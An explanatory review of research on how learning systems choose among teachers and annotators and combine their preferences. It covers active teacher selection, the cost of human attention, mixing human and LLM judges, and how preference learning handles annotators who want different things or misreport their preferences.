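Nguyen and Oudeyer set the cost at 2 for strategies that involve a teacher and 1 for practising alone, so a teacher has to produce more than twice as much progress to be preferred. When a region has enough results from one strategy, the robot splits it so that interest differs as much as possible between the parts. The robot can therefore discover that a teacher helps only with certain outcomes, without anyone defining the specialities beforehand.

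In 5% of rounds, the robot picks a goal and a strategy at random. In the rest, it picks a region and a strategy with probability proportional to how far their interest exceeds the lowest interest recorded. In about a quarter of all rounds, it also picks a goal close to the one it has been worst at reaching in that region.

For example, imagine that the robot has only one region and three strategies.

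| Strategy | Recent progress | Cost | Interest | Chance in a guided round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise alone | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Emulate teacher 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Mimic teacher 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0% |

### Whether the robot found the right teacher

Each robot made 8,000 movements, and Nguyen and Oudeyer tested it after every 1,000 on a separate set of goals. Robots using SGIM-ACTS had a lower average error than those that moved randomly, practised alone, or used any one teacher in one way throughout.

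For placing, the robot mostly made sensible choices. It seldom asked teacher 1, who couldn't place the ball, and seldom mimicked teacher 3, whose movements it misread. It mimicked teacher 2, and it emulated teachers 2 and 3 about equally often.

For throwing, the robot relied slightly more on its own practice than on any other strategy and made little use of teacher 1, the throwing specialist. This was reasonable because throwing was easy enough to learn alone and a lesson carried twice the penalty. The robot also used the other strategies quite often for throwing, which Nguyen and Oudeyer attribute to its having learned to throw early, while it was still trying every strategy.

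A test of skill would have given teachers 2 and 3 the same score and recommended teacher 1 for throwing. Recent progress reflects whether this learner can understand the teacher and whether it needs one, and changes as the learner improves. The robot practised alone more and more as training went on, and spent more of its time on placing, where it still had more to learn.

But the method needs a way to measure progress. The robot could see where the ball landed and compare that with its goal. A learner trained on preference comparisons has only a reward model built from its teachers' answers, so it might count growing agreement with a mistaken teacher as progress.

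The evidence is also limited to one simple arm in simulation, with programs as teachers. Nguyen and Oudeyer call for tests on physical robots with ordinary users. People's demonstrations would vary in quality from one lesson to the next, so recent progress would be a less reliable guide to which teacher to ask.

### Dropping a useful teacher too early

After a few poor lessons, a good teacher can rank last in the robot's record. In the three-strategy example, the strategy with the lowest interest is never selected in guided rounds, so the robot can return to it only in the 5% of rounds when it chooses at random. With seven strategies, each gets a random trial about once in 140 rounds. If a round took ten movements, 8,000 movements would allow only about six random trials of each strategy, divided between throwing and placing. Nguyen and Oudeyer did not test how often the robot abandoned a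 useful teacher.

Early lessons can also be poor for reasons unrelated to the teacher. To emulate someone, the robot has to reach the same result with movements it already knows, and at first it knows very few. Nguyen and Oudeyer point out that emulation starts to help only once the robot has a large enough repertoire. Mimicry builds that repertoire, but the benefit may appear later, when the robot is practising alone or emulating someone else, and is then recorded under the later strategy.

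The rule partly corrects itself. It averages only recent results, so a few good lessons can replace a bad record if the robot asks for them. When the currently preferred strategy stops producing progress, its interest falls too, and the robot becomes more likely to choose other strategies, except the lowest-ranked one. In guided rounds, the robot can choose that strategy again only when another drops below it.

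A developer could guarantee each teacher some lessons at the start and a few more at intervals, particularly after the learner acquires a new skill. The learner would then also get more lessons from teachers who are truly unhelpful. Erskine and colleagues' cautious starting estimates involve the same trade-off.

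## Deciding when an answer is worth its cost

Daniels-Koch and Freedman's rule sends each question to the teacher most likely to answer it correctly. But the learner can gain very little from a correct answer, and every answer takes time, if nothing else. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) instead choose teachers by how much an answer would improve the learner's estimate of the reward. They find that a less reliable teacher is often better to ask.

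### What mistakes reveal

If option A is better than option B, a teacher who never errs will always pick A, whether the gap is small or large, so the answers show which option is better but not by how much. A teacher who sometimes confuses similar options will occasionally pick B, and the frequency of these mistakes shows how close the options are.

The learner in this method holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible reward function. Before each question, it considers every teacher in turn. It works out how likely each answer is, how that answer would change the belief, and how far the new belief would be from the truth on average. It then asks the teacher with the lowest result:

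β* = argmin over β of E[error of the belief after one answer]

Barnett and colleagues measure error in two ways. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the belief and the truth, and log loss is lower when the belief gives the truth a higher probability.

For example, suppose a learner knows that A is better than B and thinks the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 3. It gives 50% probability to a gap that is 2 points from the true one, so the mean squared error is 0.5 × 2² = 2.

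| Teacher's β | Correct if the gap is 1 | Correct if the gap is 3 | Expected error after one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 50.7% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 1.91 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 1.82 |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 1.88 |
| 4 | 98% | over 99.9% | 1.98 |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |

The best teacher for this question has a β of about 1.2, and a teacher with a β of 50 helps as little as one who guesses.

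Reliable teachers are more useful than less reliable ones when the learner doesn't know which option is better. If the gap between the options is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the mean squared error starts at 8. A perfect answer cuts it to 0, and an answer from a teacher with β = 1 cuts it to 3.4 on average. The rule therefore tends to choose reliable teachers first and less reliable ones later.

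Barnett and colleagues tested this rule on a simulated restaurant recommender. Each restaurant had scores from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and spiciness, and either did or didn't cater for vegans. The learner had to find each feature's weight, from −10 to 10. It asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants, choosing among 21 simulated teachers with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Over 100 repetitions with new weights, the rule led to lower average error than always asking the most reliable teacher, always asking the one with β = 1, or picking a teacher at random. As the learner's belief about the weights narrowed, the rule chose teachers with lower β.

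The less reliable teachers in this test were still good, so the result doesn't support hiring careless ones. Apart from the teacher who guesses, the least reliable has β = 0.2. That teacher picks the better restaurant 88% of the time when the gap is 10 points and 98% of the time when it is 20, and gaps of these sizes are common on this scale. In general, once the learner roughly knows the gap between two restaurants, the most informative teacher is right about 92% of the time on that pair.

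### Acting or asking

Barnett and colleagues' learner only learns, but a working system also has a job to do and may have to stop to ask a question. Freedman and colleagues model the choice between acting and asking as a *hidden utility bandit*. (A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs.) At each step, the learner can either act or pay a teacher to compare two outcomes. If it acts, it sees the outcome and earns that outcome's utility, but doesn't see how much it earned. It aims to collect as much utility as possible in the long run, with later utility counting for less.

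The main example is a program that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. Each day it either recommends a conference, from which the student reads a random paper, or asks a professor which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. Application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, but the program doesn't know these scores.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Average relevance | Average if application papers score 6 |
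|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

ICLR is the best choice if application papers score 8, but ICML is the best if they score 6. The three kinds of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so the program can't choose correctly from the order alone.

Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), plans several steps ahead. It keeps a collection of possible versions of the problem, each with its own relevance scores and mix of papers at each conference, and gives more weight to versions that fit the evidence better. Before each step, ATS draws versions from this collection and simulates sequences of recommendations and questions in them. At the end of each sequence, it assumes that the program will keep recommending whichever conference then looks best. After many simulations,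 it takes whichever first step led to the highest average total.

The program gets no reward on a day it asks a question, so under ATS it asks only if the answer is likely to improve later recommendations enough to make up for that. Barnett and colleagues judge a question only by how much the next answer is expected to improve accuracy, even if the learner would act the same way whatever the answer.

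Suppose the only uncertainty in this example is whether application papers score 8 or 6, with both equally likely. ICLR then averages 5.8 and ICML 5.4, so the program should recommend ICLR. With the true score, it could average 5.9. Asking would therefore add 0.1 a day afterward, but each day spent asking gives up 5.8. Even if a professor could settle the matter in one answer, the program would need 58 days to make up the loss.

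### How well the planner did

Freedman and colleagues compared ATS with simpler learners on 20 versions of the problem, running each version 25 times for 1,000 steps. The main alternatives, which they call naive, mix random recommendations and questions for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, then estimate the relevance scores and always recommend the conference that looks best.

ATS earned the most discounted reward and estimated the scores most accurately. It recommended the best conference about as often as the naive learners that explored for 100 or 200 steps. According to the paper, these learners recommended it about three times as often as a program choosing at random among all six actions, and about twice as often as one choosing at random among the conferences. This implies that they recommended the best conference between half and two thirds of the time.

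The three professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The researchers had the naive learners base their estimates on the second professor, whose answers are almost random, so the comparison combines the benefit of better timing with the benefit of a better teacher.

The researchers also tested a version of ATS that could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time. It earned less than full ATS throughout and recommended all three conferences about equally often. Choosing the teacher helped, but two times out of three, a random choice from this group picks a professor who is guessing or nearly guessing, so the gain would be smaller in a group without such weak teachers.

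In these tests, ATS lost only a day by asking a question. In another test, the professors also charged 1, 2 and 3 points per answer, multiplied by a factor that the researchers varied. As the charges rose, ATS asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

### Whether the noisy professor is worth asking

Freedman and colleagues write that the program will sometimes learn more from the second professor than from the third, because the second professor's mistakes show how large the gaps are. To choose between ICLR and ICML, the program has to tell whether application papers are 3 points better than benchmark papers or only 1. The table shows roughly how many answers it needs for this if the two rates of correct answers have to differ by two standard errors.

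| Teacher's β | Correct if the gap is 3 | Correct if the gap is 1 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 50.2% | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | no realistic number |

The second professor reveals more about the gap than the third, but far too slowly to be useful in a task of 1,000 steps. Even telling a gap of 10 from no gap would take about 1,600 answers. Nearly all of what ATS learned about relevance must therefore have come from the accurate third professor, so the experiment does not support asking noisy teachers.

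A professor with β = 0.5 would be a much better source, but might still not be worth asking. Getting twenty answers would mean giving up 20 days of recommendations, or about 116 points, while perfect knowledge in the example above would add at most 100 points over 1,000 days.

Estimating the size of a gap from a teacher's mistakes also requires knowing the teacher's β, because frequent mistakes can come from either a small gap or an unreliable teacher.

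The program can partly avoid this problem by comparing one teacher's mistakes on two pairs. ICLR is the better choice whenever the gap between application and benchmark papers is more than a third of the gap between benchmark and theory papers. If the same teacher is right 82% of the time on the first pair and 88% on the second, the natural logs of the odds are about 1.5 and 2, so the first gap is about three quarters of the second, whatever the teacher's β is.

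A simpler solution is to ask the reliable professor to compare a typical day's reading from ICLR with one from ICML. With β = 50, the professor would almost certainly be right, even if the conferences' averages differed by only 0.2, but would need to know what each conference publishes. A learner that can choose its questions freely has less need to learn from a teacher's mistakes. The hidden utility bandit doesn't include such questions, because its teachers compare only single items.

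### Testing vaccines

Freedman and colleagues also applied ATS to a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which the "teachers" are medical tests. At each step, the program either gives a patient vaccine A, vaccine B or no vaccine and observes the symptoms, or pays for a test that compares two kinds of symptom. Having no symptoms is worth 8, a cough 3 and a fever 0.5. The average value is 7.5 for vaccine A, 5.75 for vaccine B and 5 for no vaccine.

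| Test | Real price | Price in the simulation | β | Chance of ranking a cough above a fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | $1.20 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 71% |
| Antigen | $42 | 0.21 | 1.32 | 96% |
| RT-PCR | $62 | 0.31 | 2.54 | 99.8% |

A program that chose treatments at random and never tested earned slightly more reward than ATS, but it never learned which vaccine was best. ATS found the best vaccine with few tests. The naive learners also found it but spent too much on testing.

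The main loss from a test is the step it takes up, which could have been used to treat a patient. A random treatment is worth 6.1 on average, so with the price of the test included, a survey loses about 6.1 and an RT-PCR test about 6.4. Choosing the survey therefore saves only 5% and gives a much less reliable answer. Giving everyone vaccine A instead of a random treatment gains 1.4 per patient, so each RT-PCR test has to improve the treatment of four or five later patients to make up for that loss.

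The random program looks good partly because the score counts only patients in the trial. A real trial also informs the treatment of all later patients, and counting them would make the learner's tests worth far more.

A noisy test has no special advantage in this example. Vaccine A leads to fewer coughs and fewer fevers than either alternative, so the program needs only the order of the symptoms, not the gaps between them. The tests are also unrealistically accurate. With these numbers, an antigen test would almost never confuse a patient with no symptoms with one who has a fever, but real antigen tests miss many infections.

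### The cost of watching

Human teachers also spend effort between answers, because they have to watch the learner to correct it at the right moment. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) count this attention as effort separate from giving advice, and measure it in two ways. One is the number of situations the teacher has to assess, which matters most for someone sitting in a self-driving car who would rather do something else. The other is how long the teaching period lasts, which matters more for an expert who has come to a laboratory to train a robot.

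A Pac-Man experiment compared several ways of using a limited budget of advice, with a program as the teacher. Under the best existing strategy, the teacher stepped in only when the learner was about to make a mistake in an important situation, one where a wrong move would greatly reduce later reward. After 200 games, learners taught this way averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best strategy. The teacher had to watch constantly for about 90 games before the advice ran out, while a teacher who corrected every mistake from the start used up the same budget in 10 games.

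Learners can reduce the teacher's burden by asking for help, but beginners are poor judges of which situations matter. Amir and colleagues therefore let the learner decide when to ask for attention and the teacher decide whether the situation calls for advice. The teacher then keeps watching until the learner no longer needs help. This required less attention than constant watching and led to similar learning gains.

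In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea with people. Their robot sorts four cups into two boxes by colour. It asks for the teacher's attention only if no action in its current state has received more approval than disapproval, and only if it has taken a minimum number of actions since its last request. While nobody is watching, it favours actions the teacher has already approved.

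In simulation, the robot needed attention for about 19 actions over 100 rounds of sorting, compared with 185 when it received feedback at regular intervals. It also learned faster. Part of the reduction depends on the simulated teacher being perfect, because the robot stops asking about a state after a single net approval.

Twelve people then taught a real robot while copying words by hand. They copied 77.5% more when the robot asked for attention than when they had to decide for themselves when to look. The robot received 48.5% less feedback and did no worse. But it took only 12 actions with each method, after 47 actions of earlier training, so a difference in learning had little time to appear. The study is better evidence that asking for attention saves people's time than that it teaches robots equally well.

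### People or AI annotators

Developers of language models can now get preference judgements from other language models. According to *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), each judgement costs a cent or less, but the scores vary between attempts and often don't match people's.

Asking a judge the same question several times and averaging the scores can reduce random variation. If one score costs c and has variance V, a budget of B buys B/c scores, and their average has a variance of cV/B. The best value is therefore the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. For example, 12 cents could buy 12 scores at one cent each, with a variance of 4, or four scores at three cents each, with a variance of 1. The averages would have variances of 0.33 and 0.25, so the more expensive judge is the better value.

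*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide a budget among judges whose prices are known but whose variances are unknown and differ from question to question. According to the paper, a small specialised judge may be more reliable than an expensive general one in some fields. However, averaging scores can't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

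One way to combine human and AI labels is to have a language model label everything and ask people only about the labels that are probably wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then rank the comparisons by how strongly the reward model's scores support or contradict each label. They trust the labels with strong support, reverse the most strongly contradicted ones, and have people judge some of the doubtful ones. They then train the next reward model on the trusted AI labels and the human answers, which are repeated four times for extra weight.

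Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when people judged 6% of the comparisons in a dataset of conversations, and from 78.8% to 88.0% when they judged 7% in a dataset of summaries. The researchers then trained language models on the resulting labels. The table shows how often another language model preferred each trained model's outputs to those of the same model before preference training.

| Who labelled the training data | Conversations | Summaries |
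|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging selected comparisons | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results probably make the method look better than it is, because a model had changed some of the "human" answers. The researchers took human labels from existing datasets, trained a reward model on all of them, and reversed those that did not match its predictions, which were 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. Another reward model can predict these corrected labels more easily than people's real answers. The corrections also required the complete set of human labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer starting without any would need only 6% or 7%.

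Human answers also achieved little on their own, because tens of thousands of poor answers can outweigh a few thousand good ones. In a test on conversations that began with a weaker model's labels, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. When Xu and colleagues gave the human answers no extra weight and kept the doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human answers.

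The potential saving is still large. If a person's judgement cost a dollar and an AI judgement a cent, having people label all 161,000 conversations would cost $161,000. Having AI label all of them and people label 6% would cost about $11,300. The saving would be somewhat smaller if people took longer on the difficult comparisons.

Routing also helps when choosing between a fast model and a slower, stronger one. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a fast reward model for most comparisons and send the rest to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. The reward model's prediction may be uncertain because a comparison is unlike its training data or because people would disagree about it. The paper's method sends only comparisons of the first kind to DeepSeek-R1, since a stronger judge may not settle disagreements between people.

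On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the fast model alone was right 87.3% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of comparisons to the judge raised this to 91.6%. Sending the same number chosen at random gave 89.1%, and sending all of them gave 92.3%.

The judge took longer on uncertain comparisons, so counting calls slightly overstates the method's efficiency. For the same running time of about 540 seconds, selective routing still did better, reaching 90.6% with 24% of comparisons sent to the judge, while random routing reached 89.1% with 42.5%. The language models trained with this feedback benefited much less. On Arena-Hard, their win rate was 29.8% with selective routing, 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% without the judge. The paper suggests sending the most uncertain comparisons to people, but does not test this.

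The value of a human answer also depends on how the person produces it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of cleaning up existing preference data. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone checked the data, and by 2.3 points when people checked it. Showing the language models similar examples that people had already judged raised the score 0.9 points more than using the models alone, so one careful human answer can improve many of the models' judgments.

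In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. With notes on what a good response should contain, they raised it by 1.1, and with a full protocol that included search engines and AI assistants, by 3.2. Each condition used a different subset of the data, and the subsets alone produced scores up to 0.6 points apart, so the 0.4 could be chance, but the 3.2 is too large for that. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to buy fewer human answers and give each annotator more time and better tools.

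GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are old models by now, and newer judges would probably need help with fewer of these comparisons. But a stronger judge doesn't solve the problem of consistent errors. If GPT-4o always prefers a certain kind of bad answer, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference, and nothing will mark those comparisons as doubtful. RLTHF checks for this by having people judge a sample of the labels that the reward model agrees with most strongly. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 conversations, which is enough to notice an error in a tenth of the trusted labels but would probably miss one that affects a few in a thousand.

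## Telling mistaken teachers from teachers who want something else

Methods for estimating a teacher's reliability usually assume that all teachers share one goal, so they count disagreement as error. Suppose ten people are teaching a robot to hand over objects. Seven want it to be fast and three want it to be gentle. Each compares a fast clip with a gentle one 100 times and picks the kind they want 90% of the time.

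Of the 1,000 answers, 660 favour the fast clip. A learner that weights all teachers equally gives that clip a lead of about 0.7 points. A learner with signed trust weights follows the majority, so it gives the seven teachers weights near 1 and the three weights near −1. Once it reverses the three teachers' answers, 900 of the 1,000 count as support for the fast clip, and the clip's lead grows to 2.2 points.

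The reversal does more harm when two clips are equally fast. The seven have no preference between them, and the three pick the gentler one. Reversing the three's answers teaches the robot that rough handling is better, although none of the teachers prefers it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that negative trust is appropriate only when teachers share an objective, and that reversing a dissenter's answers could override a valid preference. Giving the three a weight of zero would avoid teaching rough handling, but it would still ignore what they want. So would a screening test that rejected them for disagreeing with the researchers.

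### What the answers can reveal

Repeating questions identifies careless teachers, because someone who guesses will give the same answer only half the time, while each of the ten teachers above would do so 82% of the time. That figure is the same for the three as for the seven, and would be the same for a saboteur who reversed the majority's preferences 90% of the time. Repeating questions therefore can't separate honest dissenters from saboteurs, or from people who consistently misread the instructions.

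Another useful comparison shows the robot dropping the cup in one clip and delivering it in the other. People who want speed and people who want gentleness should both pick the second clip. Someone who picks the first has either misunderstood the task or wants the robot to fail. A careful saboteur could answer these questions honestly, though, so developers also need to ask for reasons or find out about the teachers' circumstances. For example, a teacher who looks after a frail parent has an obvious reason to want a gentle robot.

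Even when a teacher's reason for a preference is known, someone has to decide whether it should count. *BA-DPO* (2026) treats annotators' shared liking for long or heavily formatted answers as a bias. It found that DPO training picked up this bias in every setting and model tested, and it proposes a method that removes most of it. But some readers want long answers, and their comparisons can look exactly like those of people who mistake length for quality.

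### What ordinary preference learning does with hidden differences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a teacher's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the teacher's identity, differing instructions, momentary lapses, and preferences that change with the day of the week.

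They prove that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another one. The reasoning has three steps:

- Fitting adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average win rate matches its actual win rate in the pooled answers, apart from a small penalty on extreme scores.
- The higher an option's score, the higher its predicted win rate.
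- The option that wins more often in the pooled answers therefore gets the higher score.

A win rate measures how often people prefer an option, but not how much it matters to them. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% who don't need it and +10 to the 20% who do. Its average value is +1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But mentioning it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out.

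More answers of the same kind would not help. If the information were worth only +2 to the students who need it, everyone would give the same answers as before, but the average would be −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from such comparisons, although ordinary preference learning ranks options correctly when the hidden differences act like random noise that is the same for every option. They also point out that ignoring the strength of preferences can be a safeguard, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

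Their method gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless one in the other. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response), compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. With the new method, the responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the separate halves but only 53% for the combined data, so the hidden difference in the annotators' criteria was detectable from the data.

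Judging each response by the low end of its range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the best version. That version was right about helpfulness 66.2% of the time, 2 percentage points below the ordinary model. However, a wide range of scores may mean that people want different things or that they all find the response hard to judge, and the range alone doesn't show which.

### Why one choice model can't fit a mixed group

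Under the Boltzmann rule, the log odds that a person prefers A to C equal the log odds for A over B plus the log odds for B over C. A group of teachers who want different things can break this pattern. Suppose the seven teachers value a fast clip at 4, a moderate one at 2 and a gentle one at 0, while the three teachers value them at 0, 2 and 4. As a group, they prefer fast to moderate 65% of the time and moderate to gentle 65% of the time. A single Boltzmann teacher with those preferences would pick fast over gentle 78% of the time, but the group does so only 69% of the time. Whatever scores the learner chooses, it will mispredict at least one of the group's three rates.

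Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this failure is general and show how it can favour an option that few people want. In one of their examples, three kinds of reader, all equally common, judge summaries. The last row of the table is calculated from the readers' scores.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
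| Readers who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average score but win comparisons most often, so preference learning ranks them first. The margin is tiny, so a model trained on these comparisons would score them only slightly higher than the others. The example shows that the ranking can be wrong, but it doesn't show that the error is always serious.

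The ranking also depends on how often each option appears in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often the options appeared would change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. A developer who generates more responses of one kind could therefore change which response wins, even with unlimited data and the same annotators.

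People's mistakes reveal how strongly they feel, but anonymous answers don't show which clip has the higher average reward. If 60% of answers favour clip A, everyone may prefer it slightly, by 0.4 points. Or 70% of people may prefer it by 1.8 points while the other 30% prefer clip B by 10. On average, A is ahead by 0.4 points in the first case and behind by 1.7 in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn the ranking by average reward without some information about who answered.

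We can estimate the average preference across groups if we know which group each answer came from. Suppose three groups compare A with B, and the gaps between how much they value A and how much they value B are +1, +1 and −4. Two groups prefer A, but the average favours B. If one person from each group answers, the odds of all three picking A rather than all three picking B are e¹ × e¹ × e⁻⁴, or about 1 to 7. The log of those odds is the sum of the three gaps, so we can estimate the average from how often each unanimous answer occurs.

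The drawback is that only 8% of the comparisons in this example would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any method that trains a policy directly on comparisons and reliably finds the best average has to discard every comparison that isn't unanimous. In a test with three simulated groups, using only unanimous answers raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They suggest that fitting a reward model for each group and averaging the scores is more practical because it can use every answer.

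Other researchers change the choice model or the question annotators are asked. *MixDPO* (2026) lets the strength of preferences vary across the population instead of fixing one value. If that strength is always positive, the model still can't represent people who want opposite things. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that annotators need to compare three options rather than two.

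### Looking for minority views

A learner can also search for groups without knowing in advance who belongs to them. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) has every teacher answer every comparison, then measures how often each pair of teachers agrees. It uses these figures to give each teacher a weight, which is their entry in the lead eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the answers. Teachers who often agree with the others get large positive weights, those who guess get weights near zero, and those who regularly oppose the majority get negative weights.

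The researchers tested this on a simulated hopping robot. Eleven simulated teachers wanted it to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 steps of training, the weights separated the two groups at about zero. With 110 teachers in one group and 40 in the other, a standard clustering method found both groups. The researchers then combined the answers within each group, which produced labels with no errors for the majority and an error rate of about 1% for the minority.

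After 100,000 steps, the two groups of teachers could no longer be told apart in the data. The robot had learned to move forward and jump high together, so clips that were better for one group were usually better for the other. This was a good outcome, but it also means that a developer who finds no minority can't conclude much about the teachers' aims. A developer who wants to find a minority should include clips that force a choice between goals.

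Chhan and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They simulated all the teachers, and having everyone answer every question takes a lot of work. A developer also can't tell from the weights why a group disagrees. The earlier work behind the method used them to detect cartels, small groups trying to push the result away from the truth, and Chhan and colleagues apply the same calculation to honest minorities. If a developer used the negative weights to combine everyone's answers without first separating the groups, the minority's answers would count in reverse, as with signed trust.

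### Whose wishes the learner should follow

When teachers want different things, a developer can't decide what the robot should do from better estimates alone. Suppose the two groups would score three kinds of handover as follows.

| | Fast | Moderate | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven teachers | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Three teachers | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 7 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Score for the worse-off group | 0 | 5 | 0 |

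Averaging the teachers' rewards into one gives every teacher equal weight and leads to a fast robot. The resulting policy works without identifying the user, and a strong need can outweigh a mild preference. But the three teachers who want something else get nothing. Averaging also requires comparing how strongly different people want things, and their answers alone can't separate the strength of their wishes from their reliability.

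Maximising the lowest group score protects the worse-off group and leads to a moderate robot, which both groups can accept. Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons can't show which group is worse off. Adding 7 to each of the minority's scores would not change their answers, but it would change the lowest scores to 7 for fast, 6 for moderate and 0 for gentle, so the rule would choose a fast robot. The ranking by average score would stay the same. A developer could avoid this by measuring each group's scores from a common starting point, such as having no robot, but that requires information the comparisons don't provide. The rule can also let a very small group decide the outcome for everyone else.

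**Separate rewards for groups.** Keeping two reward models preserves the disagreement, so people can see the trade-off before deciding. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. This criterion rules out a robot that is both slow and rough, but all three handovers in the table would meet it. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes *Jury Learning*, a 2022 method that predicts individual annotators' labels and combines them in proportions that the developer sets for each group. This makes explicit whose views count. However, each group's model has fewer answers to learn from, and people who don't fit any group may still be overlooked.

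If each person has their own robot, personalisation could give all ten teachers a score of 10. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, argue for this approach because averaging over people produces inaccurate rewards and serves subgroups poorly. But the learner needs answers from each user, and personalisation doesn't help when several people share a robot. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

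They favour the average, but also say that the choice is a social and political question and that policymakers may want to give more weight to disadvantaged people. For a shared robot like this one, a moderate handover seems the better choice, since each member of the majority loses 4 points and each member of the minority gains 5. It still ranks second on average score, because the majority is more than twice as large as the minority.

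### Why teachers may exaggerate

Teachers who know that others want something different can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under Borda count, a teacher who wants a fast handover and fears that the moderate one will win can rank the moderate one last, below the gentle one. This lowers the moderate handover's win rate and improves the fast one's chances.

Averaging rewards also gives teachers a reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapted here to the robot. One teacher cares only about speed and the other only about gentleness. Behaviour A scores 0.5 on both, and behaviour B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on gentleness. If both teachers answer honestly, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so the robot learns A. If the first teacher answers as though gentleness were bad, that teacher's apparent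 value for A falls to 0 and A's total falls to 0.5. The robot then learns B, which raises the first teacher's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75.

In the worst case, one such teacher among many can make the learned policy almost worthless to the group, by pretending to care enormously about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. A method is *strategyproof* if no teacher can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total, where k is the number of teachers. The argument runs as follows:

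- A method that turns teachers' preferences into a policy works like a voting rule.
- By a classic theorem in voting theory, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.
- The fixed voter may want what everyone else dislikes, and the two fixed options may both be nearly worthless to everyone.

With ten teachers, a strategyproof method could guarantee as little as a tenth of the best result. This is a worst case, and the method may do much better when teachers mostly agree.

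The proposed method provides only part of that protection. It estimates how much each teacher values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Suppose five teachers value gentleness at 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2. If one of the last two claims a value of 100, the mean rises from 1 to 20.6 but the median stays at 1. Teachers can still gain a little because the estimates are imperfect, but the possible gain shrinks as each teacher answers more questions.

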